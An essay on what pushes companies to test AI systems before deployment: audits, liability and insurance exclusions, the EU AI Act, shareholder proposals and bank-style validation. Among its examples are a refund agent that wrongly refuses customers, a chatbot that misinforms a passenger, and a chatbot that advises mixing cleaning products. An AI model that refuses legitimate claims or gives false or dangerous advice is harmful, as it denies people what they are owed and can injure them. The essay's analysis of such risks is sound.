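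This system partly covers a refund agent. Refunds reduce revenue, so the auditor needs to know that the agent records them correctly. The controls must also guard against unauthorised payments large enough to distort the accounts. Suppose the retailer earns $600 million before tax and its auditor treats anything above 5% of that, or $30 million, as material. If the lack of a daily limit could let fraudsters take $200 million, that looks like a material weakness.

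But the auditor has no reason to object if the agent wrongly refuses 40 customers a day, because the accounts would correctly show that the retailer paid them nothing. Managers also assess the controls as they stand at the end of each financial year, so an agent launched in February could run for ten months before that assessment. The company does have to report material changes in its controls each quarter. The auditor can therefore catch weak controls before they cause harm, but usually not before the agent is deployed.

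### Lawsuits and insurance

Customers can sue when an AI system harms them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply to any company with a chatbot.

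According to the American Banker opinion piece on model risk, US courts are also placing liability on the firm that deploys the AI, and suppliers' contracts typically cap compensation at 12 months of fees. If the retailer pays $2 million a year for its model, it could recover at most 1% of a $200 million loss. The piece also cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly any firm was using generative AI in 2021, so that growth must have started from a small number.

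Liability gives the retailer's manager a reason to wait, provided harmed customers recover their losses. Suppose the $200 million failure would cost customers another $100 million. If courts made the retailer pay all of it, waiting would gain $22 million instead of $12 million, and the highest weight on today's share price at which the manager would still wait would rise from 0.19 to 0.31. If customers recovered only $20 million, that cutoff would be 0.22. The smaller recovery is more realistic when each customer loses little, because people owed $30 rarely sue and many companies' terms stop customers from suing together.

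Insurers could act earlier, since they can ask to see a firm's tests before they sell it a policy, but many are now moving away from the risk. General liability insurance typically covers lawsuits over injury, property damage or harms such as defamation. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude such claims when they arise from generative AI, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that insurers were increasingly applying to state regulators to use these exclusions.

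If the retailer's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her, a policy with this exclusion won't pay. General liability insurance wouldn't normally cover the refund fraud even without the exclusion, because the company lost its own money. Other policies might cover it, and the law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers now explicitly cover AI risks, though exclusions are more common.

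An exclusion gives a careful firm more reason to test, but a careless one may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim. A premium that depended on the firm's controls would work better. Suppose an insurer charged $24 million a year to cover the $200 million failure, or $1 million if the retailer had built the controls. Skipping the controls would save $8 million this year but add $23 million in premiums, so even a manager who cared only about this year's earnings would build them. The premium would also give investors a visible cost for a risk they can't see. However, the insurer would have little loss history to help it tell a 10% chance of failure from a 2% chance.

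### The EU's duties on firms that use AI

The EU's AI Act requires firms, including those that only use AI, to take precautions before anyone has been harmed. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

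If a logistics company in Rotterdam uses AI to assign routes based on each driver's past behaviour, that is a high-risk use. From December 2027 the company will have to follow the supplier's instructions, tell the drivers about the system, and appoint someone with the competence and authority to oversee it. It will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend the system if it becomes dangerous. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

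Unlike a bank under the 2011 guidance, the company won't have to validate the system itself. That work falls mainly on the supplier, who must assess the system before selling it. But a company that builds its own route-assignment tool on a rented model counts as the supplier and must do the testing, a duty that ordinary firms could easily overlook.

The retailer's refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, even if it can pay out $1 million a day, because the list depends mostly on a system's purpose and the people it affects. The OCC's November framework suggests ranking systems by the harm they could do and the authority they have. That would cover the refund agent but is harder to write into law.

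The delay may also encourage early launches. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company unsure whether its tool would meet the standard therefore has a reason to launch it by November 2027.

### Investors who ask for caution

Investors can also press companies to oversee AI properly. In the United States they do this most visibly through shareholder proposals, which are requests that go to a vote at the annual meeting and usually aren't binding. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes AI as an emerging topic, with proposals on board oversight, misuse of data and effects on workers.

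Support is low and falling. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by a firm that advises investors on how to vote, gives results for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which received most of the AI proposals:

| Proposal | Support in 2025 | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI proposals at the three companies, average | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Amazon: report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 20.1% | 18.4% |
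| Alphabet: report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Meta: the same report | 9.9% | 10.2% |

Shareholder support for AI proposals averaged 21.4% in 2024. In 2026 a proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI received 3.7%, and one for a worker-oriented AI council at Amazon received 0.001%. By comparison, governance proposals at US companies averaged 34% and environmental ones 16%, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

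The founders of Alphabet hold 52.9% of its votes, which lowers the reported support for shareholder proposals. If they all voted against the audit committee proposal, it won about 8% of the other votes, still very little. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone shows them a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that some may have worried about overloading audit committees, which already have many new risks to watch. Low support for a badly designed proposal therefore doesn't show that investors favor deploying untested AI.

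Ordinary firms have received few shareholder proposals about AI. Outside technology and closely related companies, Glass Lewis found one proposal about a company's use of AI in 2025, which requested a board committee on AI at Berkshire Hathaway. In 2026 it found two, one about jobs at Walmart and one about the cost of data centres at the Southern Company, a power utility. Neither was about whether the company tests its AI before using it.

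Large investors and their advisers mostly penalize poor oversight only after it has done damage. Under its 2025 guidelines, Glass Lewis would generally not oppose directors over AI unless poor oversight had materially harmed shareholders. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has told companies since 2023 that it expects boards to take responsibility for AI, but directors risk little by falling short if the fund still votes for them. Directors of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, won an average of 95% support in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026).

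Boards are responding to some extent. ISS, another firm that advises investors on voting, reported that more companies were naming AI as a board responsibility, according to Mondaq. Big funds also talk to managers in private, so the votes probably understate their influence.

Even so, the push for speed looks much stronger. Shareholders who want caution can ask for a report, but more than nine in ten votes go against them. Those who want speed can sell their shares or campaign for board seats, and most of the chief executives BCG surveyed thought their boards were already rushing. The activist threat is easy to exaggerate, though. Lazard counted a record number of campaigns worldwide in early 2026, but the Harvard forum's review found that campaigns at Russell 3000 companies had fallen nearly 75% from their 2024 peak. The two counts probably define a campaign differently. The review also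 found that the remaining campaigns were more threatening, with 38% heading for a fight over board seats, up from 7%.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to get proposals to a vote. Shareholder proposals on all topics fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), after SEC staff largely stopped reviewing companies' decisions to leave proposals out of their proxy materials. Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none of them reached a vote. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), proposed on 16 September, would abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave the matter to state law and company documents. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal powers, but it does not seem to have adopted the change as of early December.

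### Could other firms have bank-style validation?

There seems to be no detailed published plan for applying bank-style validation to retailers or logistics companies. Bank supervisors rely on several things that other firms lack:

| | At a bank | At a retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Examiners work inside the largest banks and can ask for any record | Only the auditor visits regularly, to check the accounts |
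| Secrecy | Findings stay confidential, partly so that depositors don't panic | There are no depositors to panic |
| Sanctions | Regulators can restrict what a licensed bank does | Selling shoes takes no comparable licence |
| Justification | The government insures deposits, so others may pay for a failure | Shareholders bear most of the retailer's own losses |

Taxpayers have little reason to stop an AI refund agent from losing $200 million of shareholders' money. They have more reason to care when the harm falls on people who never chose the risk, such as a warehouse worker whom an AI system sends under an unstable load, or a job applicant whom it wrongly rejects. This is a reason to regulate particular uses of AI rather than everything a company runs.

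An inventory of AI systems and their owners would be the easiest part of bank oversight for firms without a banking licence to copy. The American Banker piece cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. The same piece contains the best argument against relying on such lists, which is that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, yet both companies collapsed after accounting frauds. A legal duty to keep an inventory could likewise produce a document that nobody uses.

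Independent review before use is more valuable and harder to copy. Suppose the retailer has 480 AI systems, of which 40 can move large sums, injure someone or decide who gets a job. Reviewing each of these for 12 days would take 480 days, a year's work for two to three full-time reviewers, which a company worth $10 billion can afford. A small chain with two such systems could hire an outside reviewer for five weeks.

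But the retailer's reviewers would work for the same chief executive who promised analysts a launch date, and no examiner would ask to see their report. If supervision works because of the hours examiners put in, as the results of Hirtle and colleagues suggest, extending the rules without the examiners would leave out the most useful part. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty London Whale model even with examiners on site, so a retailer's reviewers would be unlikely to resist pressure any better.

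Supplying the examiners would be expensive. The OCC's staff specialise in banking, while a supervisor of AI at large would have to understand hospitals, warehouses and supermarkets. Outside scrutiny also has limits. Boeing agreed on reforms with the Justice Department and the aviation regulator after two fatal crashes, but its workers still left the bolts out and did not record removing them.

Requiring executives to certify AI testing personally could replace some of the missing pressure. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. A similar rule could require an executive to certify that someone independent had tested every high-consequence AI system before it went live. A reviewer who hadn't finished could then refuse to support the statement, and the executive would risk punishment for signing it anyway. Delaware law is moving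 slightly in this direction, since a case about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers, each within their own area of responsibility.

Disclosing the review backlog may suit ordinary firms better than banks. A retailer has no depositors to alarm, so it can safely publish that 31 of its 40 high-consequence systems have had an independent review since their last major change. An analyst could then ask about the other nine. If investors learned that a competitor had launched its agent without a review, they might mark the retailer down less for waiting to review its own. The company should publish only totals, because the names of the nine systems would help fraudsters.

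Managers could make the figure look better by shortening the reviews or by classifying a dangerous system as harmless. An auditor could limit misclassification by checking a simple fact about each system, such as the most it can pay out in a day, but would find it harder to judge whether 12 days of testing had been done well. Investors might also ignore the figure, since they have shown little support for AI proposals.

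Mandatory review would apply whether or not investors were interested, but it would delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones, and a retailer waiting for review can lose customers to one that ignores the rule. A narrow requirement would limit these problems. The logistics company might need a review before AI directs forklifts, but not before it drafts delivery notices. The refund agent might need only a daily cap on payments and a way for customers to have a person reconsider a refusal.
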